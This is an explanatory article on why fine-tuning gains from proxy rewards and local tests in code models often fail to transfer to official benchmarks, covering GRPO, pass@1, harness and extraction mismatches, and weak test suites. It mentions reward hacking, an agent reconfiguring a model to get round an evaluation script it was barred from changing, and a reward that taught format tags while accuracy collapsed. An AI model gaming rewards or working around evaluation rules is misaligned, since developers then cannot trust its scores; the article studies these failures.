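# Transfer from local tests and proxy rewards to official benchmarks in fine-tuning code models

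## From a training reward to an official benchmark score

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text and code, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of programming tasks. They use two kinds of number to judge whether the fine-tuning helped.

Developers compute one sort of score themselves. It may be the share of programs the model writes during training that pass their tests, a score on synthetic tasks, the result of a local test suite, or the rating of a reward model (a second neural network that estimates how good an answer is). Such a score is a proxy evaluation if the developer trains on it or uses it to guide decisions. The other sort comes from an official benchmark, a public set of tasks with its own tests, prompts and scoring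 rules, which the developer keeps out of training. Outsiders judge the model by the official score, but the model is trained only to raise the proxy. The way each score is produced helps explain why a rise in the proxy doesn't guarantee a rise in the official score.

### One task, from prompt to weight update

Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) published a collection of Python exercises called Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP) in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. One exercise is to write a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reversal. To pass the three tests, the function must return true for 73 (twice 37 is 74) and false for 70 and 23. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 MBPP tasks. This training run is a convenient example because it is small and its settings are ordinary.

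The harness, the software that runs the whole procedure, first puts the exercise in a prompt wrapper, which consists of instructions, formatting marks and perhaps the first words of the answer. The model then writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It picks each token partly at random, so repeated attempts at the same prompt usually give different programs. Zhang drew eight attempts for each task. The harness cuts the program out of each reply, which is called answer extraction, and calls it with 73, 70 and 23. The attempt gets a reward of 1 if all three results are right and 0 otherwise. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the tokens in the rewarded programs more probable, and the harness moves on to other tasks. Zhang repeated this for 400 steps.

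The reward here depends on three function calls. A function that returned true for 73 and false for every other number would receive the full reward. It would be a false positive, meaning a wrong program that passes the tests.

The official run begins after training, with the weights fixed. Zhang's models were tested on the 164 tasks of HumanEval+, which have different authors and different tests from the MBPP exercises used in training. The harness again prompts the model, extracts its code and runs it, but each result now only counts toward the score. Any gain from training on MBPP can therefore carry over to HumanEval+ only through the weights.

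Larger models now train as agents on longer jobs, reading files, running commands and editing code over many turns before tests are run to compute the reward. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model this way. Their reward gives partial credit. An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25, but one that satisfies all 12 and breaks a single test of existing behaviour scores 0. The sequence is otherwise the same as for the three-line exercise.

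### Training on the programs that pass

Developers have two main ways to use test results to improve a model's weights. The simpler one is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions token by token. The solutions can come from people, from a stronger model, or, if tests filter out the bad ones, from the model itself. *Agnostics* (2025) describes this last method, called rejection sampling, in which developers draw several solutions to each task, discard those that fail the tests, and fine-tune on the rest.

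In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers ran the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct ten times on each of a set of repository tasks and kept the 6,548 attempts that passed. One round of training on those attempts raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, an official benchmark of bug fixes in real projects, from about 11% to about 20%. The original model's main problem was badly formatted commands, and the researchers excluded turns with formatting errors from the training. So part of the gain probably came from better tool use rather than better bug fixing.

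Rejection sampling needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. In *Agnostics*, a 4-billion-parameter model solved contest problems in Fortran 0.09% of the time and produced 158 passing programs, too few to justify the sampling. During reinforcement learning on the same problems, its success rate averaged 6.64% as it improved, and it produced about 11,400 passing programs.

The other way is reinforcement learning from test results. Unlike the first, it also uses the failures, which training makes less probable, and it draws each new batch of attempts from the current model. Drawing from the current model helps even by itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared two versions of rejection sampling on mathematics, one that drew all its solutions from the starting model and one that kept drawing from the current model. The two performed similarly early on, but the second later did clearly better.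 Laboratories also combine the methods. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went through reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, then supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples that included its own best answers, then more reinforcement learning.

### How GRPO scores a group of attempts

A raw reward of 1 doesn't tell the optimiser how hard to push. A pass on a task the model always solves is no news, while a pass on a task it nearly always fails is worth a lot. Older methods trained an additional network to predict how well an attempt ought to go. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, drops that network and compares each attempt with the others at the same prompt. The result is the attempt's advantage:

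advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight programs pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing program gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a program receives that program's advantage, so the advantage doesn't indicate which line was wrong. The values for other groups of eight are as follows.

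| Programs that pass | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if passing | Advantage if failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all eight rewards are equal, each equals the mean, so the numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, which leaves the formula undefined, and implementations set the advantage to zero. The model then learns nothing from that group, whether it solved the task in every attempt or in none.

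Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that when rewards are 0 or 1, the update from a group equals the standard deviation of its rewards multiplied by the difference between the average direction that favours the passing programs and the average direction that favours the failing ones. In the two-of-eight group, the two passing programs have normalised rewards of +1.73 each and the six failing ones −0.58 each. Dividing each set's total by eight gives +0.433 and −0.433, and 0.433 is the group's standard deviation. The standard deviation is largest when half the programs pass, so an evenly split group moves the weights most.

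However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation favours questions the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. By Bay and Yearick's formula, other things equal, a group with one pass in eight moves the weights about 66% as far as an evenly split group does. Without the division, the figure would be 44%.

Groups with equal rewards are common. If the model solves a task with probability p, eight attempts all pass or all fail with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is under 1% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.1, and 66% when p is 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the recorded solve rates of an 8-billion-parameter model on 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would yield no update. *DAPO* (2025) proposed avoiding such groups by drawing extra prompts and discarding those where every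 attempt passes or every attempt fails. Mehta and colleagues' partial credit also makes equal rewards less common, because eight failed attempts rarely fail equally badly.

GRPO's narrow training signal matters for transfer. GRPO learns only from tasks that the model solves some of the time, and only from differences that the tests detect. Two programs with the same reward get the same advantage, even if one of them is wrong.

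### Pass@1, gains and transfer

Most official scores for code are some form of pass@1, the share of tasks that a single attempt solves. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gave the usual way to estimate it. The model makes n attempts at a task, and c of them pass. The chance that at least one of k attempts chosen at random from the n passes is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For k = 1 this equals c/n, so three passes in eight attempts give 0.375. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

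The score depends heavily on k. Chen and colleagues' model Codex solved 28.8% of their tasks with one attempt, and 70.2% when only one of a hundred attempts had to pass. The score also depends heavily on temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Zhang trained at 1.0 and tested at 0.8, while Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, tested at 0.2 and averaged ten runs. All of these choices are legitimate, but a training reward at one temperature and a pass@1 at another are different measurements, even on identical tasks.

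The proxy gain is the proxy score after fine-tuning minus the score before it. The official gain is the same difference on the official benchmark. Transfer is the part of the proxy gain that also appears on the official benchmark. In Zhang's main experiment, the models gained 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points on MBPP tasks outside the training set and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+. If the MBPP tasks are the proxy, about two thirds of the gain transferred. That fraction can mislead, because a point may be harder to gain on one set of tasks than on another. It is safer to judge transfer by whether there is an official gain, and how big it is, than by a ratio. Zhang also scored HumanEval+ with only its added tests, whereas the official rule requires a program to pass the original tests too.

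### Three things "held-out" can mean

Developers like to report that a gain holds on held-out data, and the phrase covers claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is about unseen tests for a task the model trained on. A developer could take the reversal exercise, call the function with a hundred numbers that played no part in the reward, and check whether it still works. This catches programs that fit only the three original calls, but it can't show that the model would solve a different exercise. Tests hidden from the model also aren't necessarily held out from training. Mehta and colleagues' agents never saw the tests that graded the requested changes, but those tests set the reward, so the training still optimised against them.

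A score on unseen tasks from the same source is a more demanding test. Zhang set aside 128 MBPP tasks for this. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) split one official benchmark of 89 tasks into 36 for development and 53 for the final test. The held-out tasks are new to the system, but they resemble the earlier ones in style, typical difficulty and their authors' habits.

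A separate benchmark changes all of that at once, and often the harness as well. HumanEval+ was such a benchmark for Zhang's models, and "transfer" in its full sense refers to this case. Other cases fall in between. For example, SWE-Bench Pro includes a private set that its makers built in the same way as the public one but from different code repositories, to check later whether developers have overfitted to the public tasks.

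### The benchmarks

HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released in 2021, has 164 Python problems. They were written by hand because the models had trained on much of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published problems. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description, and the model writes the rest. The code must pass an average of 7.7 tests per problem. MBPP, from the same year, has 974 exercises written by crowdworkers, with three tests each. Austin and colleagues included those tests in the prompt. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which extends HumanEval into HumanEval+ with 80 times as many tests and corrects some wrong reference solutions. The matching MBPP+ has about 105 tests per task by Zhang's count.

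*LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects problems from programming contests and keeps adding new ones. Each problem is labeled with its contest date, so an evaluator can restrict the score to problems that appeared after a model's training data ends. Some problems ask for a function and others for a whole program that reads input and prints output. A solution must pass every hidden test.

SWE-bench moved from single functions to whole projects. The model receives a repository and a real GitHub issue and must produce a patch that makes specified failing tests pass without breaking others that already passed. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people checked by hand. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) points out that 161 of them need a change of only one or two lines. The benchmark introduced in that paper has 1,865 tasks (731 public, 276 from private companies' code, 858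 in the private set), with reference solutions that average 107 lines across four files. Its score, the resolve rate, is the same as pass@1.

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of command-line tasks, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system. Each task consists of an instruction, a sealed software environment, a set of tests and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). The version number matters because the tasks differ between versions. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 have 89 tasks, version 3 has 74 harder ones, and version 4 removes eight of those and repairs 19.

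HumanEval and MBPP are old and largely saturated for frontier models, whose scores are so close to the ceiling that further improvement hardly shows. Ivanova and colleagues make the same point about this whole generation of fixed test sets. Models of about a billion parameters still have room to improve on HumanEval and MBPP, which is why a 2026 experiment like Zhang's uses them. SWE-bench Verified is also saturated for the strongest models, as Deng and colleagues wrote in 2025. The newer benchmarks still separate strong models. Before Mehta and colleagues trained it further, Kimi K2.7 Code solved 60.1% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks and 67.4% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, but none of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.

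### Where a gain can get lost

A gain in the training reward may not carry over to any of these scores, for several reasons. The official harness may use a different prompt wrapper, give the agent different tools, or fail to find the program in the model's reply. The tests behind the reward may check so little of the required behaviour (poor coverage) that part of the proxy gain comes from wrong programs. The model may learn to pass visible tests, or to score well with a learned reward model, without doing the task (reward hacking). The training tasks may differ in kind from the benchmark's (distribution shift). Sometimes the benchmark itself is at fault, because its tests reject correct programs (false negatives) or because its answers were already in the model's training data (contamination). On a benchmark of 164 tasks, or 66, a change of a few points may also be luck, especially if the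 developer saved several versions of the model during training and reported the best one.

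## Differences in prompts, answer extraction and agent tools

The same model weights can get very different scores on a benchmark under two harnesses that build the prompt or extract the program differently. Fine-tuning adds to the problem because the model is trained on thousands of prompts in the developer's template, and the official run may use a different one.

### A correct function that fails

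Task 50 in HumanEval is about a simple cipher. The prompt contains a finished function, `encode_shift`, which moves every letter five places along the alphabet, and the opening lines of another, `decode_shift`, which has to move them back. Here it is, slightly shortened:

```python
def encode_shift(s: str):
    """Move every letter of s five places along the alphabet."""
    return "".join([chr((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26 + ord("a")) for ch in s])

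def decode_shift(s: str):
    """Decode a string that encode_shift produced."""
```

One line is enough for a correct answer:

```python
    return "".join([chr((ord(ch) - 5 - ord("a")) % 26 + ord("a")) for ch in s])
```

The tests make up random words, encode them with `encode_shift`, and check that `decode_shift` recovers the originals.

HumanEval was designed for raw completion. The harness sends the prompt unchanged, the model continues the text, and the harness joins the prompt, continuation and tests into one file. Both functions are in the file, so the correct line passes. But if any step strips the reply's leading spaces, the return statement lands at the left margin, outside any function, and Python can't run the file.

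In chat form, the harness puts the same text inside a user's message. A model trained for chat usually replies with a sentence of English and a complete copy of `decode_shift` in a Markdown code block, between two lines of three backticks. The harness has to extract the code, because appending the whole reply to the prompt would cause a syntax error. If it keeps only the function that the task asked for, the first test stops with an error because `encode_shift` is undefined, and the task counts as failed even though the model's function is correct.

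With a prefilled answer, the harness writes the start of the assistant's reply, up to and including the backticks that open the code block, and the model almost always continues with code. Because the opening backticks are in the prompt, the model's reply contains only the closing ones. An extractor that looks for a pair will find none and may pass an empty program to the tests.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How code helps different tasks?*, found the missing helper and the lost indentation in real results. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B separately on ten kinds of Python example and compared each new model with the original on HumanEval. In 85 cases, a fine-tuned model failed a task that the original had solved. The program failed a test in 53 of these cases, had the wrong indentation in 27, and lacked a helper function from the prompt in 5. The way the harness put the program together may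 therefore explain 32 of the 85 apparent losses, or 38%.

The fine-tuned models also solved 129 tasks that the original had failed. Over 1,640 comparisons (ten models, 164 tasks), the net gain was 2.7 percentage points. It would have been 4.6 points if all 32 badly assembled programs had passed. The true figure is uncertain because Yu and colleagues didn't run repaired versions of the programs. They also sorted only the losses by cause, so some of the gains may come from formatting too. Qwen3-4B, trained in the same way, lost 154 tasks and gained 36. The harness doesn't explain most of those losses, since 131 of them were programs that ran and failed a test.

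### The text before the answer

A chat template is the set of marks that separates the system message, the user's message and the model's reply. Each family of chat models learns its own during training. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, has usually had no training in answering through one. In an informal comparison, the base version of Llama-3-8B solved 27.4% of HumanEval by raw completion and 15.9% when the problems came as instructions. The chat version scored 56.7% and 57.3%. (The method of assembling the programs changed as well, so the template isn't the only suspect.)

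Developers can easily fine-tune a model with one chat template and test it with another by mistake. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents ten hours on one GPU to fine-tune a small base model for a chosen benchmark. One agent trained SmolLM3-3B for creative writing, then found that the official script, which it wasn't allowed to change, applied a different template. It edited the trained model's configuration so that the script would treat the model as one from another family and apply the template used in training. Most developers in that position would have to retrain the model.

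The system message holds standing instructions, such as a description of the assistant's role. Its wording often matters little. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested four of OpenAI's chat models with an empty system message, one describing a generic developer, and one describing a senior Python developer with 15 years' experience. Each model's average scores under the three differed by at most 1.7 points. Whether the system message defines the model's tools can matter more. In an experiment, *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss used its tools reliably when the system message defined them, but not when the definitions were in the separate developer message, where OpenAI's guide puts them.

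Instruction text varies from team to team even for the same benchmark. Typically, problems arise when a model follows an instruction in a way the harness isn't set up to handle. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of multiple-choice cybersecurity tests, describes a simple case. One test's instructions showed the answer format with a placeholder where the letter should go, and four of the ten models had trouble with it. One copied the placeholder, two returned mostly nothing, and one continued the instructions instead of answering. All four gave valid answers once the placeholder was removed. *DevBench* (2026), a code-completion benchmark, reports a similar problem, with formatting errors changing scores substantially from one prompt format to another. It settled on a single template with worked examples of correct indentation.

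Prefilling the start of the answer removes much of this uncertainty. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the default chat prompt for HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The prompt asks for a self-contained script in a code block, then starts the reply with a sentence announcing the script, followed by the opening backticks. Asking for a self-contained script also makes it less likely that the helper will be missing, because a model that complies will copy `encode_shift` into its answer.

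Yue and colleagues re-evaluated Code-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning on about 12,000 programming problems. Code-R1's developers hadn't specified an evaluation prompt, so Yue and colleagues used LiveCodeBench's original prompt and added the opening of a Python code block as a prefill, to encourage both Code-R1 and the model it was fine-tuned from to write code. Code-R1 scored 28.6%, compared with the 29.7% its developers had reported, a difference of about three of the 279 problems.

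That match is reassuring about Code-R1's score but not about its gain. A prefill helps most when a model would otherwise fail to produce a code block, which is more likely before training than after. It therefore probably raises the starting model's score somewhat and makes the measured gain smaller. Without the prefill, part of the gain would come from Code-R1 having learned to answer in code. Both measurements are defensible, but a developer who uses a prefill locally shouldn't expect the same gain from an official run without one.

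### Where the reply ends

After completing `decode_shift`, a base model may keep writing functions until it reaches the length limit in the middle of a line, and the unfinished line makes the whole file invalid. HumanEval harnesses therefore use stop sequences, which are pieces of text that end the reply when they appear, such as a new function or class at the left margin. But if the model's solution uses a helper function written below the first function, the stop sequence cuts the helper off. A harness that stops at closing backticks will also lose the solution if the model shows a short example in a code block before its real answer.

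The limit on reply length can erase a gain when fine-tuning makes replies longer. Reasoning models write at length before they give any code, so a reply that reaches the limit before then contains no program. Jadhav and colleagues allowed ordinary chat models 512 tokens but had to allow the reasoning model o3-mini 4,096. Yue and colleagues generally allowed 16,384, and about twice that for a larger reasoning model. A developer who trains a model with a limit of 16,000 tokens and submits it to a benchmark that allows 2,000 may lose the tasks that need the longest reasoning.

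Agents are usually limited to a number of steps. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports that SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model fine-tuned for the agent harness SWE-agent, scored 39.6 on a set of coding tasks with a limit of ten steps in that harness and 63.5 with a limit of 75. It scored 66.6 without an agent harness, so the ten-step result alone would understate the model's ability on these tasks. The 7-billion-parameter version scored higher in the harness (24.5) than outside it (5.9), so removing the harness doesn't always help.

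### Cutting out the program

Extraction code is usually a few lines of pattern matching that somebody wrote for one model's usual output. It can reject correct answers in an unexpected form if the pattern is too strict, or pick up the wrong text if it's too loose. In the cybersecurity audit, one extractor took the first answer letter anywhere in a model's explanation, and the model scored 48 points below comparable models.

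When a model returns code inside JSON, a common data format, it has to write each line break as a backslash followed by the letter n. Models sometimes add a second backslash, which leaves a literal backslash and n in the program where the line break should be. Jadhav and colleagues report pass rates near zero when the harness doesn't correct for this. The error doesn't reflect programming ability, and a developer whose local harness never uses JSON wouldn't see it.

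A model trained on contest programs, which read from standard input (stdin) and print their answer to standard output (stdout), may also answer a HumanEval task with a whole program, leaving the tests no function to call. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) addresses this by revising its HumanEval prompt, which hadn't specified how to structure the code. The new prompt requires a single top-level function, arguments instead of stdin, and a code block for the final answer. The researchers loosened the extraction code at the same time.

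The opposite mistake can happen on LiveCodeBench, which mixes function tasks and whole-program tasks. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) uses a LiveCodeBench prompt with instructions not to test the code on the sample inputs and to return the function without calling it. These instructions are sensible for a function task, but a model that took them literally on a whole-program task would write a function that is never called, so the program would print nothing and fail every test. The original LiveCodeBench prompt uses separate formatting messages for tasks with and without starter code.

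### How far the wrapper alone can move a score

Jadhav and colleagues ran the most systematic test of prompt wording on a code benchmark. They combined three output formats (free text, JSON, XML), three system messages and three levels of urgency, from none to an emergency that threatens the user's job. They tried the resulting 27 prompts on the 164 HumanEval+ tasks with five OpenAI models. For each model, only the prompt and the matching extraction rule changed.

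| Model | Plain prompt | Lowest of 27 | Highest of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | 70.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 75.0% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2% | 83.5% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 90.9% |
| o3-mini | 59.8% | 59.8% | 91.5% |

The gap between the best and worst of 27 prompts overstates the effect of a typical wording change, and some of it is due to chance. Still, even the model that varied least had a gap of six points, which is larger than the gains many fine-tuning papers report. Zhang's models, for example, gained less than two points on HumanEval+.

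The effects of separate changes don't simply add together, either. On GPT-4o-mini, JSON alone raised the score from 73.8% to 79.3%. Summing the separate effects of JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency gives a predicted score of 85.4%, but the score with all three was 73.2%, slightly below the plain prompt. A developer therefore can't predict the combined effect of the differences between the local and official wrappers by testing each one separately and summing the results.

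The strangest result is o3-mini's, which scored 59.8% with the plain prompt and at least 77% with any addition, even one that only changed the tone. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that a required format gives the model's hidden reasoning a useful template, but that doesn't explain why an urgent tone also helped. It seems at least as likely that the plain prompt produced replies in a form that the free-text extractor handled badly. If so, a difference of about 30 points came from answer extraction rather than programming ability.

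These results cover only one company's models on one set of short Python tasks, and the GPT-4.1 models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions more closely, were much steadier than the GPT-4o models. Small models in the middle of fine-tuning may well be less steady than any of them. Some developers avoid the problem by not comparing their models with other companies' models. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) compares Google's models only with earlier Google models, because outside developers often report scores under their own settings.

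### Agents and their tools

An agent harness also determines which tools exist, what they're called, how the model has to write a call, and what happens after a malformed one. Models typically fail by calling tools they were trained with but the harness doesn't have.

The gpt-oss models are the best-documented example. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, but the public SWE-bench leaderboard, which uses an open harness, lists it at 26%. Mavrin read the leaderboard's logs and found 860 calls to a tool named `apply_patch`, which that harness doesn't define. The model had evidently learned in training to edit files with this tool and kept calling it.

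OpenAI hadn't published its harness or the full list of tools, so Mavrin inferred the list from the model's behaviour. Even when the prompt defined no tools, gpt-oss repeatedly tried to call a directory listing, a text search, a file reader, the patch tool and a command shell. When asked, it also named more than 170 other tools, most of which it never used. Mavrin then built a harness with the five recurring tools and Harmony, the message format OpenAI had used to train the models. Most other software translates Harmony into a more common chat format and back.

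In the new harness, the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 60.4% at high reasoning effort, against a published 60.7%, and 53.3% at medium effort, against a published 53.2%. No one outside OpenAI had reproduced its scores with tools before. In the high-effort run, Mavrin repeated attempts that overflowed the model's context window until they reached a final message, which gave the model some extra help. The medium-effort run matched the published score just as well without these repeats.

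The experiment restored the tools and the message format together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also didn't close the 36-point gap directly, because the 26% result came from the 120b model in the generic harness and only the 20b model ran in the restored one. But the larger model is presumably no worse than the smaller one, so a harness mismatch is by far the most likely reason for most of the gap.

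Fine-tuned models can acquire the same dependence. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, compared four fine-tuned coding agents with the models they started from, on SWE-bench Verified under four harnesses. OpenHands is the harness in which developers have collected most public training data for agents. Claude Code and OpenCode are full command-line products, and mini-swe-agent is a program of about a hundred lines that offers only a command shell. Subtracting the starting model's score from the fine-tuned one's gives the gain under each harness, in percentage points:

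| Fine-tuned model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | +23.6 | +21.0 | −10.0 | +29.6 |
| SERA-32B | +25.2 | +10.2 | +17.4 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | +21.5 | +27.6 | +7.8 | +7.6 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | +24.5 | +19.2 | +8.2 | +6.4 |

Fifteen of the sixteen gains are positive, so the training taught these models something that works outside a single harness. But the size of the gain depends heavily on where one measures it. Nebius's model gained 24.5 points under OpenHands, its training harness, and about a quarter of that under mini-swe-agent. The one loss has a simple cause: OpenCode couldn't parse the way SWE-Lego's model writes its tool calls, so most attempts contained no action that the harness could carry out. (The OpenHands scores of the four fine-tuned models, and of the model that Nebius started from, are figures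 reported elsewhere. Thangarajah and colleagues ran the rest themselves, which may account for some of the differences.)

Thangarajah and colleagues argue that fine-tuning creates the dependence on the harness, since the starting models' scores vary by fewer points across the four harnesses. The pattern is less clear when the drops are measured as proportions. The original Qwen3-32B fell from 29.0% under OpenHands to 8.0% under mini-swe-agent, losing 72% of its score, while SERA-32B, which was fine-tuned from it, lost 51%. The researchers attribute the dependence to planning habits that a model picks up from its training harness. When they had two of the fine-tuned models write a plan before starting, scores rose by about two points, a small part of the drops. Plans from stronger models helped much more, but such plans would probably help in any harness.

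Evidence is mixed on whether training on many harnesses solves this. The report on *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits varied tool formats in the training data for the model's steady scores across several harnesses. Nex-N1 was also trained on varied formats, but it gained much less under OpenCode and mini-swe-agent than under the other two harnesses. Training formats may need to be much more varied than Nex-N1's were, or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the stronger model, may adapt better.

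Other recent evidence suggests that the choice of harness matters less for strong models. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that for open-weight models it changed the cost of a run more than the accuracy. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran several models on 58 chains of coding tasks and found that none of three other harnesses improved on mini-swe-agent's pass@1 for any model. Between 67% and 90% of the chains got the same verdict when the harness changed. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares SWE-bench Verified scores in mini-swe-agent with those in the vendors' own harnesses, which were higher for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (52.8% and 63.7%), Claude Sonnet 4 (64.9% and 72.7%) and Gemini 3 Pro (74.2% and 76.2%). The gap is smaller for the models with higher scores, which is consistent with the harness mattering less for strong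 models, although the runs used different settings and a model near the ceiling has less room to differ.

A large harness effect is mostly a risk for smaller models, models trained on a narrow format, and models whose tool calls the harness can't parse. Many fine-tuning projects involve at least one of these.

### When the gain is the format

So far a mismatch has mostly hidden ability. It can just as easily produce an official gain without any improvement in programming. As a rough model, suppose that

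official score = share of replies the harness can read × share of those that are correct

If the official harness can read 60% of a base model's replies, and half of those are correct, the model scores 30%. Fine-tuning that only teaches it the expected format could make every reply readable and raise the score to 50%, though the model would program no better than before. If another model's replies are all readable and half are correct, fine-tuning might raise the share of correct replies to 60% but also teach the model the local wrapper's conventions, so that the official harness can read only 80% of its replies. Its score would then fall from 50% to 48% despite a ten-point improvement in correctness. The official score alone does not distinguish these cases, but running the base and fine-tuned versions under both the local and official wrappers would.

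*PostTrainBench* suggests that inflated gains are common. Its four base models average 12.8% on HumanEval when the official script puts the tasks in a chat template with no worked examples. The same weights average 31.5% without the chat template and with a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). This comparison changes two things at once, and examples can help with more than format. Still, only 3 of the 22 agent setups on the leaderboard produced fine-tuned models that averaged above 31.5% in the official run. GPT-5.2's models averaged 30.2%, which is 17 points above the base models' official score but slightly below their few-shot score. Rank and colleagues expect early gains on their benchmark to be easy because an agent can get them by teaching a base model to follow instructions and format its answers.

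In one run, the agent Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval. The base model scored 0% on 20 tasks. The agent's first training run timed out, so it cut the data to 20,000 examples and reached 28.7% on 150 tasks, then 37.3% after two passes over 30,000 examples. The whole job took a little over nine hours. In that time, a 4-billion-parameter model is much more likely to have learned to give answers the script could use than to have learned to program from nothing. The chat template can't be the whole explanation, however, because this base model scored only 0.5% with solved examples and no template. Either the few-shot prompt failed in some other way, or the training taught the model more than format.

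A small experiment from June 2026 shows how much the choice of extractor can change a score. It tested one half-billion-parameter model with a single random seed on school mathematics (the GSM8K problem set) rather than code, so the exact figures shouldn't be taken as general. A stronger model read 500 replies and judged 140 of them (28%) correct. Accepting the right number anywhere in the reply would have given a score of 38%, taking the last number would have given 27%, and requiring the answer tags requested in the prompt would have given 9%. If the tags were required, a model could triple its score by learning to use them.

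The same experiment also used each extractor as a training reward. Taking the last number was the most accurate extractor, but training on it gave the worst result, 32% on 50 problems against 46% for the untrained model. The ranking changed when the replies were sampled more randomly. With so few problems and one seed, this is only a hint that an accurate extractor needn't be a good reward. Rewarding the tags alone had a much clearer effect, with tag use rising from 44% to 100% while accuracy by the last-number rule fell from 23% to under 3%.

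Supervised fine-tuning can make a model depend heavily on a particular prompt. Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, trained models to choose one of five decisions about a planned product change, which again isn't programming. Their fine-tuned Qwen3-32B got 8 of 11 cases right with the prompt it was built for and none with a generic one, where it gave answers outside the five options. The original Qwen3-32B varied less between the two prompts. The same training recipe lowered the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 46% to 6% on 50 cases, and 35 of its answers were unreadable. Unreadable answers don't explain the whole drop, because only 3 of the 15 readable ones were right, no better than guessing.

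## Tests that reward wrong programs

Even when the harness extracts every program correctly, the reward can be misleading, because tests check a program only on the inputs they contain. Suppose a task asks for a function that decides whether the brackets in a string are balanced, and a model writes this:

```python
def balanced(s):
    return (s.count("(") == s.count(")")
            and s.count("[") == s.count("]"))

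assert balanced("([])") == True
assert balanced("([)") == False
assert balanced("()[]()") == True
```

All three asserts pass. But the function only compares totals and ignores the order of the brackets, so it fails on a string that closes a bracket before opening one:

```python
assert balanced(")(") == False
```

If the suite has only the first three tests, this program is a false positive and gets the same reward as a correct one. It looks like an ordinary bug rather than an attempt to exploit the tests. The tests accept it every time the model writes it, so the reward error doesn't average out over more attempts.

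### How many wrong programs get through

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, the 2022 paper on DeepMind's contest-programming model, estimated how often tests accept wrong programs. Li, Choi and colleagues read a sample of accepted solutions by hand. On their raw collection of contest problems, which had about 12 tests per problem, they judged 62% of the accepted solutions to be wrong. They then created new test inputs by altering existing ones, kept an input only if known correct solutions agreed on the output, and dropped problems that still had too few tests. With about 200 tests per problem, the estimate fell to 4%, but 46% of accepted solutions were still either wrong or too slow.

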